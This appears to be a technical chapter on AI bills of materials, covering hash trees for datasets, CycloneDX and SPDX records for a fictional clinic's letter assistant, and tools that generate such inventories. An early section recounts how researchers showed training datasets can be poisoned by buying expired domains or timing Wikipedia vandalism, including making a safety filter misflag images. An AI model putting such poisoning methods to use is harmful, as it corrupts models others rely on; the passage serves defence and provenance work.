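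One hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed but not what. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, does both. For the clinic's 40,000 letters it works like this:

1. A program hashes each letter, which gives 40,000 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 20,000.
3. It repeats this until one hash is left, after 16 rounds. That is the root.

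The developers can show that one letter belonged to the set by supplying only that letter and at most 16 other hashes. An auditor can then recompute the path to the root without seeing the remaining 39,999 letters. If two versions of the set have different roots, a program can find the altered letter by following the branches whose hashes differ. Even five billion items need only 33 rounds. The developers must record the order of the letters and how they treat the leftover hash in a round with an odd number of hashes, because either choice changes the root.

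A hash cannot show that the contents were good when someone took the snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined the twice-monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. The snapshot program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise an article shortly before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and everyone who downloads that snapshot gets the false text with a correct hash. The paper estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, but conceded that bans and limits on editing would probably prevent anything on that scale.

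### Datasets that are only lists of web addresses

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of image files. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each, and users have to download the images from their original sites. Publishers distribute datasets this way because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. A hash of the list detects changes to the list but not to the images at those addresses.

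Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit the gap. When the owner of a web domain stops paying its regular fee, anyone can buy the domain and control what appears at every listed address on it. Carlini and colleagues looked up which domains in ten such datasets had expired and what they would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

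The researchers then bought some of the domains to find out whether anyone was still downloading from them. They served only error messages, and over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the harm, they trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images with harmful ones. The original images came from domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second experiment, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

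Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack for real. Their result still matters for an inventory because two developers can truthfully record the same dataset, with the same version and the same hash of the list, and have trained on different pictures.

The remedy is to hash each picture when the publisher first lists it and to discard any download that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets' publishers added such hashes, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to check them. However, the check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the mismatched images had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Some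 software tolerates such small changes, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that passes its check.

The download procedure can also change a dataset. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting exactly 100,000 images from the Incidents1M list, using a program that replaced each dead link with one of the 1.7 million remaining links. This is a sensible way to get a full set, but the same program would collect a different 100,000 images a year later. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids much of this problem because its publishers store the images themselves.

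A developer who trains on a linked dataset should record the root of a hash tree over the files that the download program saved, because only this identifies the training data. The developer should also record the hash of the list of links and whether the program checked each item's hash.

### Private, personal and synthetic data

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents an AIBOM for research centres that, like the clinic, hold sensitive records. The AIBOM contains a SHA-256 hash of the model, but for the training data it has only a reference to the source and the conditions of access. Adding a root hash of the data would take little work and would let an authorised inspector confirm later that the clinic had handed over the right letters.

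Plain hashes of personal records can reveal what the records contain. If the clinic's letters follow a template, someone who knows a patient's name and appointment date could write out every plausible version, hash each one and look for a match. The usual defence is a salt, a random value that the clinic keeps secret and the program adds to each letter before hashing. Even then, a hash the clinic can link to a patient may count as personal data under EU law, so the developers should publish only the root.

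Salts also help when a patient asks the clinic to erase a letter. If the clinic deletes the letter and its salt, the hash left in the tree is a random-looking number that nobody can connect to the patient, and an inspector can still verify the other 39,999 letters against the old root. The next version of the dataset gets a new root. These steps don't settle what to do about an adapter that has already learned from the letter.

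Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model wrote, can pass on that model's errors. Suppose the developers had added 5,000 letters from a hosted model to cover rare conditions. If that model tends to mix up two units of dosage, the adapter may learn to do so as well, and comparing the weights will not reveal the connection. The entry should therefore name the generating model and version, the prompts, the settings, the date and any filtering that followed. The developers also need to keep the letters, because the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone wants to generate them again.

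### What Croissant adds

A dataset's hash contains no information about how a program should read the data or which part the developers used for training. Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, provides much of this information. A machine-readable Croissant file accompanies the dataset and gives its name, version, licence and source. It also lists the data files with their hashes and describes the records inside them, including whether each belongs to the training or test portion.

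Croissant's main attraction for the clinic is that it keeps the description separate from the data. The developers could give a buyer a Croissant file describing the dataset as one file with a certain hash, in which each record has a field for the doctor's notes and one for the finished letter, without sharing any of the letters. An AIBOM could link to that description instead of repeating it.

Croissant does not close the gap that Carlini and colleagues exploited. If the data file is a list of web addresses, its hash covers only the list, and the publisher has to add a column with a hash for each picture. The format also does not show which models were trained on the dataset, so the AIBOM still has to provide that link.

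### Where identification still fails

Two people who both use SHA-256 can still compute different root hashes for the same model. The `sha256sum` method above is easy to repeat but is not a standard. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a standard, a format that lists every file with its hash and puts a digital signature over the list. García Veytia (2025) proposed adding a command to the OMS software that prints only the root hash. By default the command skips Git's own files, and the user can exclude others, so two people may get different values for the same folder. Model repositories also have to choose which files to exclude when they receive an upload, as the developer ralphbean points out in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. Registries that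 store models as container images (packages for running software on any machine) compute yet another value.

The clinic's base model could therefore appear in four inventories under four correct identifiers, and a scanner comparing them would find no match. The hashes of the three individual files are the safest identifiers to compare, so an inventory should always include them, whichever root hash it uses.

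Version names are even less reliable. A purl is valid without a version, but it then refers to whatever the repository currently holds. Adding the commit hash fixes the reference but makes it harder to specify a range of vulnerable versions. A warning about Log4j can cover every release before a certain number because release numbers have an order. Commit hashes have no order, so a warning about a model has to list each affected commit or refer readers to the repository's history, which the owner may have deleted.

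The largest gap is the lack of a standard identifier for parts and mixtures of datasets. Developers rarely train a language model on one dataset as published. They may take a web snapshot, filter out two thirds of it, add code and repeat the encyclopaedia articles three times. Safronov and colleagues present an AIBOM that can group several datasets under one signed entry, but they list the right level of detail for training subsets as an open problem.

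For now, a developer can write a recipe file that lists the hash of each source dataset, the version of the filtering program, the proportions, the repeats and the random seed, and then hash that file. The hash identifies the mixture for anyone who has the recipe, but it does not make mixtures searchable. Two developers who used the same filtered subset would describe it in different words and get different hashes, so a responder looking for every model trained on that subset would have to read the recipes one at a time.

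## Writing the record in CycloneDX or SPDX

Once the developers have hashes, purls and a lineage for the clinic's assistant, they need to record them in a format that other people's programs can read, which in practice means CycloneDX or SPDX. A CycloneDX file is mostly a list of components, each containing its own details. An SPDX 3 file is a graph in which every model, dataset and library is a separate entry, connected to the others by typed links.

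### Current versions

Ecma International's General Assembly adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* in December 2025. CycloneDX's release announcement listed additions for citations (which record who supplied each piece of information), patents and standard lists of cryptographic algorithms, but no new fields for models or datasets. The model fields draw heavily on a TensorFlow toolkit that its maintainers have since archived. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) promises significant improvements in future versions.

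The CycloneDX project has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma to approve it in December. Version 2.0 will let producers declare which tools an agent may call and where it needs human approval, and separately record what the agent actually did. The project promises that existing files will keep working, so developers have little reason to wait for it.

SPDX 3.0 is still the version to use. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of 3.1 for testing in January, warning that some features might change or be removed, and its website still listed nothing newer in August. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updated AI and Dataset profiles, new profiles for services and hardware, and 76 relationship types, up from 59. The plan for a second candidate includes the security of AI agents.

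### How CycloneDX describes a model and a dataset

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, with the same name, version, purl and hash fields as a library. It can also have a model card, which in CycloneDX is a structured block rather than a web page. The card describes the model's task, architecture, training data, test results and known limitations. Only this type of component can have one, so the clinic's developers can attach a model card to the base model and the adapter but not to the assistant as a whole.

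The author can describe a dataset inside the model card, or list it as a separate component of type `data` and refer to it from the card. CycloneDX recommends a separate component for most security work because it can hold the dataset's provenance and attestations (signed statements about how the dataset was made). A separate component also has fields for a version and a hash, which the description inside the card lacks.

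The `dependencies` field lists what a component needs to run, while `pedigree` lists the models it came from. The adapter should have both, because it cannot run without the base model and its developers trained it on top of that model. A quantised copy would have only a pedigree, since it runs without the original.

Settings such as the number of layers have no fields of their own, so authors record them as properties, which are free-form name-value pairs, using agreed names such as `cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:num_hidden_layers`. Authors can also describe the training run, including its software, hardware and steps, under `formulation`.

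### The clinic's record

This CycloneDX 1.7 fragment covers the adapter, the letters and one of the base model's three weight files. The hashes are fictional but full-length, because a shortened hash would make the file invalid.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "assistant",
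      "name": "letter-assistant",
      "version": "1.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "base-model",
      "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
      "version": "3f9c1a7e5b2d4c6f8a0e1b3d5c7f9a2b4d6e8f01",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@3f9c1a7e5b2d4c6f8a0e1b3d5c7f9a2b4d6e8f01",
      "components": [
        {
          "type": "file",
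          "name": "model-00001-of-00003.safetensors",
          "hashes": [
            {
              "alg": "SHA-256",
              "content": "7c419b0e52d7a6f3184cd95e7b2031fa8c66e4d20b975a1f83ce70b964d2e09a"
            }
          ]
        }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "adapter",
      "name": "letter-adapter",
      "version": "1.0",
      "description": "Adapter weights in a pickle file",
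      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "e83b1f6074c9d2a50b6e97f1c4583ad829f70e6bd1a64c938e05b7f26c3d914a"
        }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@3f9c1a7e5b2d4c6f8a0e1b3d5c7f9a2b4d6e8f01"
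          }
        ],
        "notes": "Fine-tuned as an adapter; base weights unchanged"
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "letters" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "letters",
      "name": "clinic-letters",
      "version": "2026-03-01",
      "description": "40,000 letters used for fine-tuning",
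      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" }],
      "properties": [
        {
          "name": "example:hash-tree-root:sha-256",
          "value": "a17c04e95fb83d26c90e71ba48d6f25c137ae80db2c5964f60f9d31e87a24b5c"
        }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["base-model", "adapter"] },
    { "ref": "adapter", "dependsOn": ["base-model"] }
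  ],
  "compositions": [
    {
      "aggregate": "incomplete",
      "assemblies": ["base-model"],
      "dependencies": ["assistant"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The entry `{ "ref": "letters" }` links the adapter to its training data. The G7 list has no element for this link. The letters are not a dependency, so a program that follows only the `dependencies` list won't reach them, even though they are in the file.

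The letters' hash is stored as a property rather than under `hashes` because it is the root of a hash tree. Recipients would expect a value under `hashes` to be the hash of a file, so anyone who hashed the archive of letters would get a different value and might suspect tampering. The drawback of using a property is that recipients have to know what its name means.

The last block marks the record as incomplete. A full version would add the other two weight files, PyTorch and its dependencies, the inference server, and the system prompt as a hashed file. The moderation service would go in a separate list called `services`, where the author can also state what kind of data it receives. The developers could then change `incomplete` to `complete`.

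The examples in the CycloneDX guide are simplified, so copying them is risky. Some use `composition` where Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has `compositions`, or a single object for `formulation` where the standard requires a list. One example leaves the commit out of the purl for a fine-tuned model's parent. Another classifies weight files as datasets, so a search for training data would return the weights too. The complete example for a text-to-speech model on the CycloneDX website is a better starting point.

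### The same record in SPDX

In SPDX 3.0, the adapter is an `ai_AIPackage` and the letters are a `dataset_DatasetPackage`. A separate relationship entry of type `trainedOn` links the adapter to the letters. Every entry has an identifier in the form of a web address, so another SPDX file can refer to the same letters without describing them again. By contrast, a CycloneDX `bom-ref` such as `letters` only has to be unique within its own file.

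The table shows where the same information goes in each format. The rows marked G7 are elements of the G7 list that have no natural field in either format.

| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Component of type `machine-learning-model` | `ai_AIPackage` |
| Dataset | Component of type `data` | `dataset_DatasetPackage` |
| Version | `version` | `software_packageVersion` |
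| Package URL | `purl` | `software_packageUrl` |
| File hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Original developer; supplier | `manufacturer`; `supplier` | `originatedBy`; `suppliedBy` |
| Parent model | `pedigree.ancestors` | Relationship `descendantOf` |
| Needed in order to run | `dependencies` | Relationship `dependsOn` |
| Training data | `datasets` in the model card | Relationship `trainedOn` |
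| Test data | The same `datasets` list | Relationship `testedOn` |
| Training settings | `properties` | `ai_hyperparameter` |
| Known limitations | `technicalLimitations` in the model card | `ai_limitation` |
| Sensitivity of a dataset | `classification` | `dataset_confidentialityLevel` |
| Completeness | `compositions` | `completeness` on each relationship |
| Moderation service | `services` | None (3.1 adds a profile for services) |
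| G7: data usage | None | None |
| G7: security controls | None, only conformance to a standard | None, only conformance to a standard |
| G7: dataset statistics such as averages | None | None |
| G7: uptime and response time | None | None |

Of these gaps, data usage matters most to the clinic. The author can describe it in a property or a comment, but no scanner will look for it there. CycloneDX 2.0 should help, because its planned data profiles cover why a product uses data and the obligations that apply until someone disposes of the data.

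Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX has a model field that distinguishes pickle files from safetensors files. The fragment records the file type only in the adapter's description, where a person will see it but a program probably won't detect it.

### How a working group chose the SPDX fields

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) describes how the AI and Dataset profiles were developed. The SPDX community formed a working group in 2021 and let anyone join its weekly calls. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, but only 20 had attended more than six.

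The group considered 103 candidate fields and settled on 36. (The AI profile has 20 and the Dataset profile 18, which suggests that the total counts shared fields once.) To be accepted, a field had to serve the purposes of an AIBOM, have a workable representation and win consensus. Practitioners resisted exhaustive drafts because their organisations don't keep such detailed records. The group therefore created a single bias field, `knownBias`, for biases that someone has already documented. After a question at a 2023 conference about searching the energy and test-result fields, the group replaced the free text in those fields with structured values.

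Only five of the model fields are required, and all five are general SPDX fields such as the version and download location, so a producer can fill in every required field without revealing anything about the model's training.

In one of four checks, Rajbahadur and colleagues compared the finished fields with laws and standards. The fields could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the researchers drew from Articles 49 and 60 of the EU AI Act, and everything they looked for in EU and US rules on medical devices. But those two articles cover registration and testing, not the longer technical documentation that the Act requires of high-risk systems. The researchers also acknowledge that the medical rules fit partly because they ask for summaries and descriptions, which can go in free-text fields. Programs can do little with the contents of such fields, which can hold almost anything.

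For the second check, the researchers took 46 requirements from eight studies of compliance, risk and supply chains, and matched all of them to fields. Two working groups reviewed the result in sessions with 12 and 4 participants. They broadly agreed with it but said a line-by-line review would take longer. The four-person session was with the SPDX group that had designed the fields, though the researchers did not take part in the reviews.

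The interviews are more independent evidence, because the ten practitioners came from outside the working group and described what they would want to know about an AI system without seeing the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 had a place for everything they mentioned except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1. This omission affects the clinic because its system prompt is part of the configuration.

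A team at a large multinational software company tried out the fields between June and September 2024. The fields covered everything in the company's internal checklists for developers and could supply 60% of the fields in a model card. For models from other organisations, programs could fill in 40% of the fields using web pages and public APIs, so people preparing an AIBOM for such a model have to find the remaining 60% themselves or leave it blank.

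These checks show that SPDX has fields for most of what people want to record. They did not test whether suppliers fill in those fields truthfully, or whether a responder could use them to find every model trained on a bad dataset. Rajbahadur and colleagues did not run the same checks on CycloneDX, so the results are no reason to prefer SPDX, and the paper does not present SPDX as the definitive choice.

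### What conversion loses

Suppose the developers kept back another 2,000 letters to test the adapter. In SPDX they would link the adapter to the 40,000 letters with `trainedOn` and to the 2,000 with `testedOn`. CycloneDX has one list for both, so a converter would put the two sets together. If someone later found wrong doses in the test letters, a reader of the converted record could not rule out that the adapter had learned from them. Converting the file back to SPDX would not restore the distinction unless the converter had saved it in a property.

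Conversion from CycloneDX to SPDX loses other details. A CycloneDX test result can include a confidence interval and the name of the part of the benchmark it covers. SPDX 3.0 stores only a name and a value, such as `f1` and `0.4669192` in an example from the SPDX AI Working Group. CycloneDX pairs each ethical risk with a way of reducing it, and a converter would have to put both in free text or drop them. The moderation service has no equivalent in SPDX 3.0, so a converter would have to omit it or record it as a package the clinic had installed.

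Names, versions, purls, file hashes and ordinary dependencies should carry over between CycloneDX and SPDX, because both formats have direct fields for them. A developer who has to supply both formats should keep one file as the master and generate the other from it, without editing the generated file by hand. Counting the models, datasets and training links in both files after each conversion can reveal losses, since a converter can drop a link and still produce a valid file.

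### Choosing a format

A developer should first find out which formats its customers' software can read. CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that support its format, but some of these may import a file and ignore the model card. With SPDX, the main concern is the version. The tool directory on the SPDX website has labels from 2.0 to "3.0 Complete", and a tool limited to the 2.x versions cannot read the AI and dataset fields. Many customers will already receive SPDX files for ordinary software. The Python Software Foundation, for example, has included them with official Python releases since version 3.14, according to SPDX. Before signing a contract, the developer could send the buyer a sample file and ask them to look up which datasets the adapter was trained on. If the buyer's software cannot show this, the format is unsuitable or the buyer needs another tool.

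Neither format has a clear legal advantage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires only a common machine-readable format. Their formal status differs, though. CycloneDX 1.7, which includes model fields, is already an Ecma standard. The current ISO standard for SPDX dates from 2021 and covers version 2.2.1, which has no AI profile. ISO lists SPDX 3.0 as a draft that will replace it, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026) gives 8 June 2026 as the end of the public comment period. A contract that specifies only "ISO/IEC 5962:2021" therefore requires a format without dedicated fields for models or datasets. The draft has separate conformance rules for the AI and Dataset profiles, so a buyer who wants SPDX 3.0 should name both profiles.

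SPDX is more convenient for an organisation with many related models. A laboratory that trains 30 adapters on the same dataset can describe the dataset once and link each adapter to it with a relationship. CycloneDX files can refer to one another through BOM-Link, but each adapter's pedigree repeats the parent's details, as in the fragment. An author who corrects the parent's entry therefore has to correct every copy.

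The clinic's developers have one product, one adapter and an outside moderation service, so CycloneDX 1.7 suits them better. It can already describe the service, whereas SPDX users have to wait for version 3.1. If the developers later test the adapter on separate letters, they should add a property to each dataset stating whether they used it for training or testing.

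## Generating the inventory with tools

The clinic's developers could write their record by hand because the assistant has only a few parts. A company with hundreds of models needs programs to do most of the work. These programs get their information from the page where a developer published a model, the files of the finished product, and the records of a training run.

### Reading a model's repository

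The OWASP AIBOM Generator creates a CycloneDX 1.6 file for a model hosted on Hugging Face. The user enters the model's name, and the program collects the metadata, model card and configuration from its repository. It also calculates a completeness score, which OWASP presents as a measure of how well the model is documented. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) reports that the tool's developers launched it in spring 2025 and later gave it to OWASP.

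*ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar program in more detail. ALOHA downloads the model card, which has structured metadata at the top and free text below, and copies the metadata field by field. If the metadata names datasets, ALOHA fetches their descriptions from Hugging Face and adds a component for each.

The free text is harder to parse, because the program has to find information by its heading and many developers ignore Hugging Face's template. D'Avino and colleagues reviewed the headings in the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models and matched every common variant to a section of the template, such as "Overview" to "Model Description".

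This approach needs no access to the product, so a buyer can use it before signing anything. But it can only find what the developer published. ALOHA's example inventory, for a model called bitnet_b1_58-3B, gives the licence and architecture but has an empty dataset list and no file hashes.

### Scanning the product

A scanner starts from the product's source code, disk or container image. AIROM (2026), an open-source scanner still at an early version, looks for model files, calls to hosted models, prompts, datasets and AI libraries. It identifies weight files from their first bytes and headers without loading them, so it can examine a pickle file without running any code hidden in it. It also computes SHA-256 hashes and can link an adapter to its base model.

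AIROM also records the file and line where it found each item. If an auditor asks why the inventory lists a hosted model, the developers can show the line of code that calls it. An item may still be irrelevant to the product. When AIROM scanned its own source code, 180 of the 185 components it found were test examples. It now hides such items from its default view.

Trusera's *ai-bom* is another scanner that outputs CycloneDX. Cisco's open-source scanner also identifies which parts of a program use each model or tool, and can analyse container images. In Cisco's newer releases, the `analyze` command requires a language model, so a company that can't send its source code to an outside provider should check which models it can run locally.

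### Recording during training

Scanners do not detect the clinic's 40,000 letters in the finished assistant, so the developers have to record them during training. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* suggests that training libraries such as PyTorch may need extensions to capture such details.

Many developers already use MLflow, a program that logs the settings and results of training runs. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator built on it. AIGen copies structured values, such as settings and test results, from MLflow and uses a language model to write descriptions from the training code and documentation. If one source has no value for a field, AIGen tries the next source on a list set by the user. It outputs an SPDX 3.0 file.

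Pepe and colleagues added MLflow to eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields that AIGen produced. They judged 59% perfect and 32% good with only minor omissions. The values copied from MLflow were consistently right, but the language model sometimes invented details or lost context in long files. It also struggled to describe a model's limitations, which often weren't in the code or documentation. Developers who use AIGen should therefore review the written descriptions before publishing them, and could use CycloneDX 1.7's citations to record which fields a language model wrote.

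Some other generators sign their records during training, so that a recipient can detect later changes.

### One run on the clinic's assistant

The clinic's developers need all three approaches, plus an ordinary SBOM generator. A run could go like this:

1. Before training the adapter, they set up MLflow and add a tag containing the root hash of the letters.
2. After training, they run AIGen on the MLflow record and the training code.
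3. They run the OWASP generator on the base model, using the command in OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* instructions: `python3 -m src.cli example-lab/base-7b --output base.json`.
4. They scan the installed assistant with `airom scan ./letter-assistant -o cyclonedx=scan.json`.
5. They run an ordinary SBOM generator on the same folder, because AIROM covers AI packages rather than every library.
6. They merge the results and fill the gaps by hand.

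| Part | Repository metadata | Scan of the installed assistant | Training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, purl, licence and whatever the card states | Format, architecture and hashes | Name, if the developers logged it |
| Adapter | Nothing, because nobody published it | File, hash and probably its base model | Settings and test results |
| 40,000 letters | Nothing | Nothing | Root hash, from the tag |
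| Base model's training data | Dataset names, if the card lists them | Nothing | Nothing, because Example Lab trained it |
| PyTorch | At most the name of a related library | Installed version | Version used in training, if logged |
| Inference server | Nothing | Name, if the scanner recognises it | Nothing |
| Moderation service | Nothing | Provider, if the scanner recognises it | Nothing |
| System prompt | Nothing | File, if it looks like a prompt | Nothing |

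The moderation service is easy to miss. AIROM recognises hosted models from nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but a smaller company's service may look like any other web request. The developers can write a detection rule for it or add it to the inventory by hand. They also have to record each tool's permissions and what the moderation company does with the drafts.

Merging also takes care. The OWASP generator has no option for choosing an older commit, and its `--version` option only changes the label. If Example Lab has updated the repository since the clinic downloaded the model, `base.json` may describe different weights from those in `scan.json`. The two files may also give the base model different purls, and a program that merges by purl will then list it twice. AIGen's SPDX output needs converting, but with a single adapter it's easier to copy the few training values by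 hand.

For later releases, the developers can use `airom diff` to compare a new scan with the last one. The command can stop a release when someone has added an unapproved hosted model.

### What 97,940 generated inventories contained

The largest test of repository metadata so far used the OWASP generator. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face and generated 97,940 inventories for models with more than 100 downloads. Of these inventories, 82,591 were for text-generation models. The completeness scores all fell between 46.6 and 68.7 out of 100, with a mean of 54.31.

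The generator sorts fields into five categories. For each category, it multiplies the share of fields that are filled by a weight. The last column below shows the weight times the mean share filled.

| Category | Weight | Mean share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required CycloneDX fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component details | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
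| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then lowers the score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, and by 20% if four or more are. It deducts another 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing. The actual mean score is about 5% below 57, so nearly every inventory apparently received only this last penalty.

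Every inventory got the first 20 points, which are for required fields, because the generator itself fills in items such as the format's name and a serial number. Most of the variation in scores came from the model card. The share of its fields that were filled had a correlation of 0.888 with the final score, compared with 0.003 for metadata, which barely varied.

The individual fields are more informative than the score:

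| Field | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |

Almost every inventory had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. A program that checks only whether the field is empty would pass nearly all the inventories.

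Developers who documented one aspect of a model were more likely to document others. They listed technical limitations for 49.04% of models with both a paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were quantised or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, so a high score doesn't mean that a model came from its original developer.

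Erfan and colleagues' score also doesn't count file hashes or parent models, which a responder needs, so a good score is no evidence that an inventory contains either.

### Fields that the generator left empty

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 inventories. At least some of these developers had very likely written about those subjects.

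The heading counts by D'Avino and colleagues point to the generator instead. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 699 cards had a section called "Uses", 343 one called "intended use" and 1,118 one called "Training Data". Some of these sections may contain only the template's placeholder, "More Information Needed", but surely not all of them. If the generator had filled the intended-use field only for the 699 models with a "Uses" section, the figure would have been about 0.7% rather than zero.

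ALOHA itself found more when D'Avino and colleagues ran it on a random sample of 312 models, each with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It extracted intended uses for 24.68% of them and test results for 13.14%, while the OWASP generator left its field for test metrics empty throughout the larger study.

The figure for descriptions looks wrong for the same reason. ALOHA found descriptions for 134 of the 312 models, and the researchers found another 122 by hand under headings it had not recognised. In total, 82% of the models had descriptions, against 0.22% in the larger study. Popular models probably have better documentation, but that can't explain so large a gap. The OWASP generator has optional switches for summarising descriptions and for filling fields with a language model. Erfan and colleagues don't mention using either, but they warn that the generator's extraction logic may have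 affected their results.

The figure for datasets, however, reflects information missing from the repositories. ALOHA found datasets for 88 of its 312 models, and the manual search found them for 30 more. The other 194 cards, or 62%, named no dataset, close to the 61% in the larger study. Across all fields, 77.62% of what ALOHA failed to report was not in the card, 21.56% was under an unexpected heading, and the rest was on pages that require the reader to accept conditions.

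A better generator could recover many descriptions and intended uses, but no generator can recover dataset names that the developer left out. OWASP plans to improve extraction.

### How much generators disagree

In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners on the same 100 open-source agent programs, in which a language model can call tools or hand work to other agents. Cisco's scanner listed 141 components, Drako's listed 971, and Trusera's listed 3,615. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the scanners count, since Trusera's total includes many software packages. The numbers are closer for models alone, but Cisco's scanner still listed only 90, compared with 201 for Drako's and 236 for Trusera's.

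The scanners recorded even less about how the parts fit together. Trusera's found no relationships and Cisco's found 22, nearly all between an agent and its model. AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues wrote, found 1,008, including links between agents and the tools they can use. This is useful because a flaw in a tool matters most if an agent can reach it. But the researchers tested AgentFlow on the relationships they had designed it to find, and a higher count can include mistakes. A fairer test would start from a list of each project's components, written by people who built none of the tools.

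Generators for ordinary software also produce conflicting inventories, although they have had years more development. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared GitHub's and Microsoft's SBOM tools on the same projects. For Go projects, the tools agreed on 76.8% of components ignoring versions, but only 32.6% when versions had to match. For PHP projects, they agreed on only 43.0% even ignoring versions. A wrong version can lead a responder to patch a safe library or, worse, leave a vulnerable one unpatched.

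In an example from *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), a direct scan of a software environment reported a vulnerability in PyTorch 2.7.1 (installed as torch), while a scan of an SBOM for that environment reported none. The two methods had picked up different sets of packages. The paper recommends using the SBOM scan to eliminate warnings and then investigating PyTorch separately. The second step is essential because a scanner can't warn about a package missing from the inventory.

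A developer who can afford the time should run two generators and look into every model or library that only one of them lists.

### The AI Risk Scanning pilots

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) describes three attempts by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to document AI models for security. In the first, called Smurf, the team designed an AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to usage limits. They found that people couldn't fill it in by hand for large numbers of models, and that many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify.

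In the second pilot, the team tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's own language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that had never been published. The team recommended giving each answer a source, a link and a confidence level, and allowing "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. They also wanted separate questions for developers and deployers, since a clinic that runs a model can describe its server but not how someone else trained the weights.

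For the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), the team replaced much of the questionnaire with automatic checks on the model's files and behaviour. They tested it on a four-bit copy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. AIRS blocked a file in an unsafe format from loading and rejected a weight file in which the testers had changed one byte. These two staged cases are a useful demonstration, but they do not measure how often AIRS would block a harmless model or miss a more subtle problem.

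Nathanson and colleagues rightly concluded that a list of components can't show how those components combine to create a vulnerability. The checks in AIRS still need a list, because whoever runs them must know which files to test and what their hashes should be.

### Checking an inventory on arrival

Suppose a second clinic buys the assistant and receives an AIBOM with it. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that CISA's 2026 guidance tells organisations to settle coverage and corrections in their contracts but gives them no way to detect an omission. The clinic therefore needs its own checks and should agree on them with the supplier before the first delivery.

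The first check is for required fields. A CycloneDX or SPDX validator can confirm that the file has the right structure, but all 97,940 inventories in the Hugging Face study had their required CycloneDX fields, so this test is easy to pass. The buyer should also look for the fields it asked for: a version, supplier and file hashes for each model, the parent of each derived model, and a link from each model to its training data. A minimum completeness score is a poor substitute, since a supplier can raise its score by adding a link to a paper.

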